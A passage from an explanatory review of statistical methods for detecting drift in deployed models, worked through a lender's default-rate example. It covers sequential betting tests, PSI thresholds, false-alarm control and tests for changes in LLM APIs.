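DDM also detects drift more slowly the longer it runs, because p_i is an average over the whole history. Suppose the lender's default rate is 5% for ten days, or 6,000 loans, and then rises to 8%. DDM would declare drift after about 1,400 more outcomes. If the rate had been 5% for a year before the rise, DDM would need about 7,000.

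Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, discards old data when they no longer match the new:

1. Add the latest value, between 0 and 1, to a window of n recent values.
2. Divide the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. Repeat this for many possible dividing points.
3. For each division, compare the difference between the two averages with ε_cut = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.
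4. If any difference is at least ε_cut, declare a change, drop the oldest values and check again.

If the values are independent and their average has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN drops data at a given step is at most δ. This guarantee applies separately to each step, so with δ = 0.01 and 600 outcomes a day, it would permit up to six false alarms a day on average. ADWIN produces far fewer in practice because the bound is very conservative, but the lender can't calculate how many from the guarantee.

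That caution also delays detection. If the default rate rose from 5% to 8% after a year, the formula would require about 10,700 new outcomes, or 18 days of lending. A version that accounts for the small variance of rare events needs about 2,600, but it relies on an approximation. Once ADWIN drops the old data, 8% becomes its baseline, so the lender still has to compare the current rate with its 7% tolerance.

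### Testing by betting

A betting test gives a guarantee for the whole life of the monitor. As in the fairness audit by Chugg and colleagues, the test treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. Timans and colleagues apply the idea to any loss z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the expected loss is above a tolerated level ε. After t outcomes, the wealth is

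M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

The betting rate λ_i sets the size of each bet. It must be at least 0 and below 1/ε, so that wealth can't become negative, and it must be fixed before z_i arrives. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ.

With a tolerated default rate of 7% and a betting rate of 0.46, each default multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.43 and each repayment multiplies it by 0.968. If exactly 7% of borrowers default, the average multiplier is 0.07 × 1.43 + 0.93 × 0.968 = 1, so the gambler expects to break even. At a lower default rate, the gambler expects to lose.

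The guarantee holds under constant checking because choosing when to stop can't make a fair game profitable. Suppose many lenders have models that stay within tolerance, and each sets δ to 0.01 and stops as soon as its wealth reaches 100. Their average wealth remains at most 1. No more than 1% of the lenders can therefore reach a wealth of 100, since otherwise the average would be above 1 even if all the others had lost everything. The general form of this result is Ville's inequality.

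The number of outcomes needed for an alarm depends on how fast wealth grows when the tolerance really has been exceeded. Suppose the true default rate is 10%. A betting rate of 0.46 is then the best fixed choice, and the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

0.10 × ln(1.429) + 0.90 × ln(0.968) = 0.0062

per outcome. Reaching 100 takes ln(100)/0.0062, or about 750 labelled outcomes. The lender makes that many loans in little more than a day, but must still wait 90 days for their outcomes. The number varies considerably, with a standard deviation of about 500.

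A true rate of 8% is much harder to detect. Even the best fixed bet for that rate needs about 6,250 outcomes, and a betting rate of 0.46 would lose money on average. Since nobody knows the true rate in advance, Timans and colleagues adjust the bet as outcomes arrive:

λ_t = max(0, min((m − ε)/(v + (m − ε)²), 1/(2ε)))

Here m and v are the average and variance of the losses seen before time t. The bet is zero while m is within the tolerance ε and grows as m rises above it, up to a limit. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier losses.

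The test requires only that the expected loss, given everything seen so far, stays within ε at every step, whereas the simple charts require independent outcomes. After a large employer closes and several of its workers default, the expected default rate among the next borrowers may be above 7%. An alarm would then be correct under this test, even if the rate for the whole year stayed below 7%. The order of outcomes matters, so the lender should enter loans in order of approval, once each has reached 90 days. If it entered defaults as they happened and repayments only when loans ended, early results would look far worse than the loans were.

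### How the betting test performed

Timans and colleagues tested the method on three streams, with a tolerated error rate of 10% and δ = 0.1. In the first, a model had to recognise unfamiliar images, whose share of the stream rose in steps. In the second, a classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 labelled land use in images from the next five years. In the third, a model predicted the condition of a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. In the last two, an error meant the correct answer was outside the model's set or range of answers.

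For each stream, the researchers ran the experiment 50 times, monitoring many possible decision thresholds for the model in parallel. They compared the betting test with a simple rule that raised an alarm as soon as the average observed error exceeded 10%. The table gives average delays in time steps, with one case per step.

| Stream | Outcomes used | Simple rule, delay | Settings where its false-alarm rate exceeded 10% | Betting test, delay |
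|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | All | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| | Last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images | All | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| | Last 50 | 101 | 6% | 239 |
| Ship's turbine | All | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| | Last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these experiments, although its settings allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. It was therefore stricter than necessary, which probably explains part of its delay. The simple rule's average delays are understated because they count false alarms as negative delays. The betting test was also faster than two other sequential tests that controlled false alarms on these streams. For example, with all the unfamiliar-image outcomes, those tests took 694 and 807 steps.

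These experiments used recorded or constructed streams in which the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction. They show that the method can detect realistic kinds of drift, but not how it would perform with the lender's delayed outcomes. As with subgroups, the false-alarm guarantee applies to each monitored setting separately.

### Detecting a change after a long good period

The table also shows how much old data can slow detection. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the time before the change, because new evidence of the change must outweigh all the earlier evidence that the model was working.

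The effect is severe with a fixed bet. If the lender uses a betting rate of 0.46 and the default rate is a normal 5% for ten days, the 6,000 outcomes reduce the gambler's wealth to about 10⁻³⁵. If the default rate then rises to 10%, the gambler needs about 13,000 outcomes, or 22 days of lending, to regain the lost wealth, and then another 750 to reach an alarm. The adjustable bet avoids most of these losses by betting nothing while the average default rate is below 7%. But the average includes the good period, so it would stay below 7% for about 4,000 outcomes after the change.

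Using only recent outcomes helps, but Timans and colleagues warn that it can increase false alarms. The lender can safely use a short window to choose its bets, because the bets still depend only on the past. If the lender instead recomputes its wealth from a short window, each new window adds another chance of a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own monitor also responds slowly to late harm, because it tests the model's average loss since deployment. It computes an upper bound on the average loss in the baseline and a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. Both bounds allow for chance, and the lower bound remains valid under constant checking. The lender could use this method if it were unsure of its 5% baseline. The betting test of Timans and colleagues takes the tolerated level as given,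 but it tests whether the expected loss has exceeded that level at any step.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments mostly test whether the monitor ignores harmless changes. They gave a model trained on handwritten digits several kinds of altered images and tolerated a ten-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits within the frame consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm, although a person would probably consider it the least serious alteration. On photographs with artificial fog, only the heaviest fog consistently did enough harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 paper, also tests the average since deployment, but supplements a small number of true labels with predicted ones so that fewer true labels are needed.

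One way to handle late changes is to keep starting new tests. *E-detectors* (2022) turns this into a general method. Suppose a new gambler with a wealth of 1 joins every day and bets on each outcome from then on. The monitor adds up the gamblers' wealth and raises an alarm when the total reaches 370. While the model stays within tolerance, the gamblers can't expect a profit, so on average their total is at most the number of days so far. The average run length is therefore at least 370 days.

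If defaults rise to 10% on any later day, the gambler who joins that day has lost nothing during the good period. With the best fixed bet, that gambler's wealth reaches 370 after about 960 outcomes, or less than two days of lending. However, the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, as a control chart does.

A long average run length also doesn't rule out early false alarms. If a monitor has a 50% chance of raising an alarm on its first day and otherwise raises none until day 740, its average run length is about 370 days. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by a fixed time. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for the sum of gamblers' wealth, the probability of a false alarm within m days is at most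 m divided by the alarm threshold. For the lender, that limit is about 8% in the first 30 days.

The second paper also shows how to limit the lifetime probability of a false alarm. Each new gambler starts with a smaller stake than the last, instead of a wealth of 1, and the stakes never total more than 1. With δ = 0.01, the alarm threshold is again 100. A gambler who joined after a year would start with about 0.00003, so detecting a rise to 10% would take about 2,400 outcomes. The lender would wait about four days of lending instead of two, but the lifetime false-alarm probability would be limited to 1%.

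*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another method for when the operator doesn't know the normal average loss in advance. It calculates two ranges of plausible values for the average loss, one working forwards from the start of the data and the other backwards from the present, and raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. The expected detection delay is shorter when the harm is greater.

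### Conformal martingales

Betting can also test for any change in the data, without a tolerated level of loss. A conformal test martingale does this by ranking how unusual each new case is:

1. Give each case a strangeness score, such as the gap between the predicted default risk and the actual outcome, recorded as 0 or 1.
2. Compute a p-value for the new case, roughly the share of cases with scores at least as high. Break ties at random.
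3. Bet on whether the next p-value will be low or high, and multiply the wealth by the result.
4. Raise an alarm when wealth reaches a chosen threshold c.

If the order of the cases carries no information, as when they are independent draws from one distribution, every p-value is equally likely, so no bet can be profitable on average. The probability that wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. One simple bet on low p-values multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p. A very strange case with p = 0.05 raises wealth by 45%, and an ordinary one with p = 0.6 lowers it by 10%.

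The weakness is that growing wealth is evidence of change, not of harm. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these martingales responded similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, and consistently detected only sharp changes. They couldn't detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because they compared each case only with others from the same shifted stream. Their wealth can also fall again as the new pattern becomes normal.

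*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) handles harmless changes by using importance weighting to match the old cases to the new mix of inputs. The monitor then raises an alarm only if outcomes are unusual for the new mix, or if the new inputs are too unlike the old ones for weighting to work. The guarantee therefore depends on the weights being right. A later version of the paper corrects earlier ones, which left out a key assumption of the theory.

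A second martingale monitors only the inputs and helps identify the cause of an alarm. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. The weighted monitor adapted without raising an alarm when patients became somewhat younger, but it raised one when they became much older than those in the training data. It also raised an alarm when the relation between age and sepsis changed, while the input monitor detected nothing, which pointed to concept drift. The rise in the lender's borrowing costs would produce the same pattern, but only after outcomes arrived.

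Prinster and colleagues write that conformal martingales tend to detect harmful shifts faster than methods that track loss directly, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found them inferior for sharp shifts soon after deployment. This may be partly because Prinster and colleagues start with labelled data from before deployment, so even the first shifted case can be compared with earlier ones, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations gave the martingales at most 100 normal cases. Because the lender has a stated limit of 7%, a direct test of the default rate is easier for it to interpret, but a weighted martingale would be more useful for finding out why an alarm occurred.

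## Setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

The lender can test its default rate against a stated limit of 7%. Most other measures it monitors, such as the approval rate and the mix of applicants, have no stated limit, so someone has to choose one. A threshold that is too sensitive produces false alarms, which staff learn to ignore, while one that isn't sensitive enough lets harmful drift continue. The mathematics of this trade-off is old and reliable, but the evidence on how people handle it in live systems comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

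### Statistical significance and practical importance

A significance test run on a year's applications detects falls in the loan approval rate that are too small to matter, but on a small sample it can miss serious ones. If the rate falls from 60% to 50%, one applicant in ten loses a loan, yet a one-sided test at the 5% level on 50 applications detects the fall only about a third of the time.

The lender can fix this by testing against a tolerance, as it already does with defaults. It can set the tolerance at the smallest change that would lead it to act. If it would investigate 20 extra refusals a day but not five or ten, its tolerance is two percentage points of approval, and the null hypothesis becomes "the true approval rate is at least 58%" instead of "the true rate is still 60%". The table gives the approval rate below which each test, again one-sided at the 5% level, raises an alarm.

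| Applications in the window | Testing for any fall | Testing for a fall of more than two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a day) | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| 7,000 (a week) | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| 365,000 (a year) | 59.9% | 57.9% |

With more data, the first threshold approaches 60%, and the test raises alarms over smaller and smaller changes. The second threshold approaches 58%, so more data make the test more accurate without triggering alarms over ever smaller changes.

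A fall just beyond the tolerance is still very hard to detect, so the lender also needs to choose the smallest fall that it must not miss. If it chooses a fall to 56%, the sample-size formula for audits gives about 3,800 applications, or four days' worth, for 80% power.

Choosing a tolerance is harder for inputs, because the lender doesn't care about the mix of applicants for its own sake. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, link that mix to losses. If no risk grade's share of borrowers moves by more than δ, the average default rate can't change by more than δ times the sum of the grades' default rates. Suppose the lender has five equal grades with default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 11%, which average 5%. The rates sum to 25%, so shifts of up to eight percentage points in each grade's share can't add more than two points to the average default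 rate. Because the shares must still add up to 100%, the largest possible increase is actually 1.2 points, which occurs when the two safest grades each lose eight points of share and the two riskiest each gain eight.

The link assumes that each grade's default rate stays the same, but that rate can change even when the shift is easy to see. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* describes a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new company enters the market and checks everybody's credit for its advertising, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody has become less likely to repay. The review classes this as a change that doesn't really affect accuracy. That seems wrong for any lender that keeps using the score, because it would start refusing good customers.

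Potgieter and colleagues turn their tolerance into a test with three outcomes. The test divides the chi-square total by the number of cases and uses two tolerances, δ and a larger multiple, Mδ. If the resulting figure is low enough, the lender keeps using the model. If it is higher than a shift of δ could plausibly produce, the lender rebuilds the model. If it falls in between, the lender monitors the model more closely. One setting controls the risk of rebuilding the model after a tolerable shift, and another controls the risk of continuing to use it after a shift as large as Mδ.

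This design is sensible, but Potgieter and colleagues suggest setting δ to a fixed number of standard errors, which partly defeats its purpose. For a grade that holds 20% of borrowers, one standard error is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 borrowers and 0.04 with a million. The tolerable shift would therefore shrink as the number of borrowers grew, and a large bank would again raise alarms over trivial changes. The lender would do better to set δ according to its effect on losses.

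### The customary limits for PSI

The usual limits for the population stability index (PSI) are meant to show whether a shift is important without using a statistical test. Potgieter and colleagues trace them to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who also named the index. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis didn't state a hypothesis or derive the limits from an error rate. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, a doctoral dissertation by Yurdakul (2018), criticizes later users of the limits for the same omissions.

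People still use the thresholds for the population stability index anyway. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *Population Stability Index* gives 0.1 and 0.25, while *Metric Hub* gives 0.1 and 0.2. Nobody seems to have a good argument for one upper limit over the other.

Their main defect is that PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed, because chance always moves some cases between bins. With B bins, n cases in the window and m in the baseline, its average without drift is approximately

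E(PSI) ≈ (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

The table applies this to ten bins and the lender's baseline of 30,000 applications. The other columns use the chi-square approximation.

| Cases in the window | Average PSI without drift | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 0.2 | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 83% | 35% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 2% | 0.17 |
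| 200 | 0.045 | 2% | Almost none | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | Almost none | Almost none | 0.017 |
| 7,000 | 0.0016 | Almost none | Almost none | 0.003 |

With 50 cases, an unchanged population produces an average PSI of 0.18. With 7,000 cases, the same value would be about a hundred times the average for an unchanged population and would almost certainly reflect real drift, but a monitor with a limit of 0.2 would raise no alarm in either case.

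The approximation is rough in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings and counted how often PSI reached 0.25. With ten equal categories, 50 cases and no drift, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of datasets, compared with 19% under the approximation. They also simulated a population with a true PSI of 0.1, roughly the result of half the categories growing from 10% to 13% and the others shrinking to 7%. PSI then reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases, 25% of samples of 100, 4% of samples of 200 and 0.03% of samples of 500.

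The last result, which they present as a failure to detect a moderate shift, is what a limit of 0.25 should produce when the true value is 0.1. The limit may be too high for the lender's purposes, and more data will not fix that. In small samples, however, the index mostly measures noise.

### A simulation of repeated false alarms

Singh also ran drift detectors on the 14-column census records without adding any drift. Singh drew a fresh batch of records on each of 30 simulated days, counted the days with an alarm, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The detectors were PSI with a limit of 0.2, KS tests, MMD, a classifier test, and the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which directly estimates how far apart two distributions are.

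| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| KS tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The table shows the average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm. PSI goes from constant alarms to almost none as batches grow, which broadly fits the formula, and Singh concludes that PSI suits only batches of more than about 200 cases. That cut-off isn't a general rule, because it depends on the limit, the number of bins and the number of columns. For 14 independent columns with ten bins each, the approximation predicts about seven days with an alarm at 100 cases and fewer than one at 150, well below the 29 and 12.2 in the table. Rare categories probably account for much of the difference, since PSI can rise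 sharply when a small batch happens to miss one, though Singh doesn't explain how empty categories were treated.

The other rows are harder to believe. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one alarm on 51% of days, or about 15 days in 30, but the table shows 0.2 to 0.4 for the KS tests. Even a single test should raise an alarm on 1.5 days in 30. Related columns and repeated values make false alarms less frequent than the nominal level implies, but a gap this large suggests that the tests were not run as described.

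The paper's text says that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but its tables give identical counts with and without the correction for all three detectors and every batch size. The software may have already applied a correction in the "uncorrected" runs, which would explain the identical counts. The paper also gives the corrected significance level for 14 columns as 0.007 instead of 0.0036 (0.05/14). It claims that the correction reduces sensitivity to drift, which is generally true, but the tables contain no corrected results under drift to support this.

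The finding about PSI in small batches still holds, because the formula and the simulations by Potgieter and colleagues independently support it. The experiment's low false-alarm counts for the other detectors aren't a reliable basis for choosing between them.

### Monitoring many measures

The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the lender monitors 20 measures and one of them changes by 2.8 standard errors, which a single test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. With the correction, each test runs at the 0.25% level and detects the change only 41% of the time. Getting back to 80% takes 90% more data, so a one-week window has to grow to nearly two weeks.

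False-discovery control asks for less. Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm in a set of tests, whereas this approach limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows for k tests and a tolerated share q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with q × i/k.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is within its limit, and raise an alarm for that measure and all those before it.

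Suppose the five smallest of the lender's 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.1. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0025 and raises one alarm. With q at 5%, Benjamini-Hochberg compares the five smallest with 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125 respectively and raises four.

The gain from using false-discovery control instead of Bonferroni depends on how many measures have changed. If 10 of the 20 change by 2.8 standard errors, false-discovery control has about a two-thirds chance of detecting each change. If only one changes, it does little better than Bonferroni. The false-discovery guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

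When applied to each day's set of tests, the method limits the average share of alarms that are false, counting a day without alarms as zero. On most days nothing has drifted, so any alarm on those days is false. If a lender sets q at 5%, more than 5% of its alarms over the year may therefore be false.

A simpler solution is to set alarms on fewer measures. The lender might choose the default rate, the approval rate and the approval ratio between groups, and use the other 17 measures only to find the cause when one of those three moves. Correcting for three tests leaves power at about 66%. The lender would lose some early warnings, but it would know what each alarm was about.

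### How many alarms are real

Even a single good test can produce mostly false alarms, if harmful drift is rare. Suppose that 1% of weeks contain harmful drift, that the test detects it 80% of the time, and that it raises a false alarm in 5% of other weeks. Of 10,000 weeks, 100 contain drift and produce 80 alarms. The other 9,900 produce 495. The share of alarms that are real is

80 / (80 + 495) = 14%

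The lender should expect two or three false alarms a year and, on average, less than one real alarm every two years. The 1% is an assumption, because no study has established how often deployed models drift harmfully, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. Even at 2%, only about a quarter of alarms would be real.

Lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising power does. If the lender lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.5% on the same data, power falls to about 50%, but half of all alarms are then real. A test that never missed drift but kept the original false-alarm rate would raise the share only from 14% to 17%.

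Requiring an alarm in two consecutive weeks works better still, provided that the drift lasts and the weeks are independent. The false-alarm rate is then 0.25% and power is 64%, so 72% of confirmed alarms are real. However, detection takes another week, and false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a seasonal change, would easily pass this check.

Monitoring many measures without correcting for multiple comparisons produces many false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each tested weekly at the 5% level, 64% of drift-free weeks have at least one alarm. Fewer than 2% of the weeks with an alarm contain harmful drift, so ignoring the monitor would be reasonable.

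### Alarm fatigue

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). The engineers often set an alert on every input column and every output, and their most common complaint about data errors was alerts that went off while the model was working adequately. Teams grew tired of these false alarms and silenced some alerts, which risked hiding a real drop in performance.

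One engineer said about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. Some of those alerts may have been correct but not urgent, so the 90% figure isn't quite a false-alarm rate. Another engineer's team paired each new member with a colleague during on-call shifts, because newcomers couldn't tell which alerts to act on. That engineer's company had also built a tool to track which alerts people ignored. None of the engineers reported that their company had found thresholds that caught real problems without many false alarms.

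The study also describes how false alarms can lower a system's accuracy. Some systems reject a prediction when a data check fails and use a fallback instead. If the check is wrong too often, the fallback makes more of the decisions, and overall accuracy can fall. For the lender, the harm from a false alarm therefore depends on whether the alarm sends an e-mail or restricts the model.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) repeats the finding about silenced alerts, but it is a later version of the same interview study, so it doesn't confirm the finding independently. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) provide more independent support in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, some of whom mentioned alert fatigue, noisy drift alerts and the difficulty of setting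 thresholds. However, only about a third of respondents answered the question on challenges, and the paper doesn't report how many raised each point.

The problem seems to be widespread and unsolved. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which report trouble with alert quality or thresholds. Nineteen propose ways to address it, such as thresholds that adapt to the data, but the review still lists how to balance sensitivity and false alarms in a principled way as an open problem. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate theirs in live production. None of these interviews and surveys measured how much harmful drift people missed because they had stopped looking at alerts, so the link from alert fatigue to harm is plausible but unquantified.

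### Calibrating a threshold on past data

Since no universal threshold exists, the lender has to find its own. It can do so by running the monitor on its records before anyone relies on it:

1. Write down the smallest change worth acting on, and what staff will do after an alarm.
2. Set a false-alarm budget, meaning the number of false alarms a year that staff can investigate properly.
3. Replay past weeks in which the model worked acceptably, and choose the threshold that keeps to the budget.
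4. Insert known drift into other past weeks, and record how often and how soon the monitor raises an alarm.
5. If it takes too long, change the window, monitor fewer measures or accept a larger budget, and run the replay again.

Suppose the lender allows one false alarm about defaults every two years, or about 1% of weeks. A week's 4,200 loans produce 210 defaults on average. If loans were independent, the standard deviation would be 14 and the threshold about 243 defaults. By replaying past weeks, the lender might find that the standard deviation is 21 because defaults are correlated. A threshold of 243 would then cause about three false alarms a year, six times the allowed rate, so the lender should use about 259.

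A year of history has only 52 weeks, too few to estimate a level that one week in a hundred exceeds. Resampling can produce more examples from the same data. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) describes a resampling method for monitors with overlapping windows. The method repeatedly splits the baseline at random into a smaller baseline and a short artificial stream, runs the detector on the stream, and uses the results to set a threshold for each step. The thresholds vary by step because consecutive windows share most of their cases, so a window that follows a quiet one is less likely to raise an alarm. The method aims to keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step, however long the monitor has run.

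The lender should resample whole weeks, because shuffling individual cases would destroy the clustering that raised its standard deviation from 14 to 21. If bad weeks tend to come together, it should resample longer blocks. It should also check the outcomes of the weeks it replays, since unnoticed drift in those weeks would push the threshold too high.

If several checks share one budget, the lender has to divide it. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), which chooses data-quality checks for recurring data feeds, does this automatically. It estimates each possible check's false-alarm rate from the feed's history. It then adds checks one at a time, preferring those that catch the most additional problems per unit of false-alarm rate, until it has used up the budget. Finally, it compares the chosen set with the best single check and keeps whichever catches more. The paper proves that the result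 achieves at least 32% of the best possible score, a weak guarantee, though greedy methods like this often do much better in practice.

A threshold that passes the replay may still miss drift, so the lender needs the fourth step. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) looked for settings at which several detectors raised no false alarms on artificial streams without drift, then tested the detectors at those settings on streams with a known change. DDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, could be set to raise none, but it then missed every instance of one kind of concept drift. ADWIN missed 60% of the same changes.

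Oda also found that a threshold can fail on new data. A reimplementation of WATCH raised no false alarms on the streams used for tuning, but it raised one on two of five new streams without drift. The lender should therefore set its threshold on one part of its history and check it on another. Oda's own detector made no errors in the main benchmark's 40 runs, but with so few runs, Oda estimates that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Requiring no false alarms is also stricter than most operators need, and allowing a few might have improved the results of some rival detectors.

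The inserted drift should include changes the lender fears, such as a rise in defaults from 5% to 8% or monthly incomes entered in an annual-income field. It should also include changes the lender considers harmless, such as a younger mix of applicants, because alarms over these use up staff time too. A default rate of 8% produces about 336 defaults a week, so a monitor with a threshold of 259 detects it almost every time in the first full week of affected loans.

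The recorded delay should run from the start of the drift, including the wait for outcomes. In Oda's simulations, making labels 1,000 cases late postponed the detection of concept drift by exactly 1,000 cases. The lender's alarm would come 97 days after defaults rose, when the first week's loans had all reached 90 days. A two-week window would raise that delay only to 104 days, so the lender can use a strict threshold and plenty of data for defaults. For approvals, which the lender knows the same day, the extra week would double the delay.

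## Detecting drift in language models and AI agents

The monitors described so far work on numbers and categories, such as risk scores, approvals and defaults. A large language model produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An AI agent uses such a model to choose actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. The model receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose the lender adds an agent to prepare its 1,000 daily applications for the credit model. The agent reads payslips, confirms each applicant's identity, requests a credit report and asks for missing documents.

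The same prompt can produce different outputs because the model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it has computed. In an agent, an early difference can also affect every later step. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of drift, and the baseline has to include repeated runs of the same task.

Such a system can also change without any retraining. The company that provides the model may update it, or store its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely to cut costs. The lender's staff may reword the agent's instructions, a credit bureau may alter its data service, and the agent's memory of earlier cases may grow. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for managing agents in financial institutions, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) note that a provider's updates happen outside the institution's change control. The lender could therefore be running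 a different model a day after validating its agent.

### Changes between versions and within a run

An agent's behavior can change when its model, instructions or tools are updated. It can also change gradually during a long run, as the agent accumulates messages, results and notes. A test that detects changes caused by an update may miss those that build up during a run.

| What changes | Fixed test prompts in a new session | Live runs compared with a baseline |
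|---|---|---|
| The provider's model | Can detect it | Can detect it, but a new mix of applicants can look the same |
| The lender's instructions or tools | Can detect it if the test uses the same instructions and tools | Can detect it, with the same risk of confusion |
| Memory carried between cases | Miss it unless the test loads the memory | Can detect it |
| Context that builds up within one run | Miss it | Can detect it if the runs are at the same stage |

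An agent may read documents at the start of a case and write a summary at the end, so it uses different tools at the two stages even when it is working normally. The lender should therefore compare the late steps of a run with the late steps of earlier runs.

### Fixed test prompts and tests on text

An operator can send the same set of prompts at regular intervals, with the same settings. Since the inputs are fixed, any difference in the outputs must come from the system or from chance. If the operator already knows the right answers, it can measure accuracy without waiting for labels. The lender could keep 250 old payslips whose incomes staff have verified and have the agent read them every week. By the sample-size formula for audits, 250 payslips are roughly enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. But this test would not reveal that the agent misreads a new payslip format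 that applicants have started to send.

Open-ended text has no single right answer, but an operator can still test whether the distribution of outputs has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this for models that users reach through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a provider and receiving outputs. They collect outputs from the API and from a trusted reference, such as the same API at an earlier date, and compare the two samples with maximum mean discrepancy. Their measure of similarity between two outputs to the same prompt is

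k(y, y′) = the number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token

If each word is a token, "the applicant earns 3,000 monthly" and "the applicant earns 3,500 monthly" match in four of five positions. If a new model version adds "Certainly" to the start of the first sentence, every word moves along one place and no positions match. A test that compares outputs position by position can therefore be more sensitive to a harmless opening word than to a wrong income.

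In simulations, Gao and colleagues drew ten outputs for each of 25 prompts from each model. At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models stored at lower precision or altered to watermark their text. Its power was much lower against the mildest reduction in precision, to 16 bits. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new data) more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

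In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's released weights, whereas at a 5% significance level only one or two would be flagged by chance. This is good field evidence that some providers' versions differed from Meta's at the time, but it can't be used to judge today's services.

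*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less favourable results for the same test. The test's power to detect lower precision in a smaller model stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Both studies used outputs of up to 50 tokens and the same randomness setting, so neither explains the disagreement. The 2025 study also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, which can cause false alarms. An operator monitoring for change over time can reduce this problem by taking the baseline from the same API. Comparing two batches from the same day would then show how much the service varies without drift.

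If the operator has its own copy of the model, it can use the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. The test takes one output from the API for each prompt and typically 100 from the operator's copy. It then ranks the API's tokens by the probability the copy assigns them. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. A lender that rents a model with secret weights can't run this test.

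### More sensitive tests of APIs

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token of output and tests whether the average log probability of each token has changed. The method uses averages because the values usually vary a little between identical requests. The paper reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

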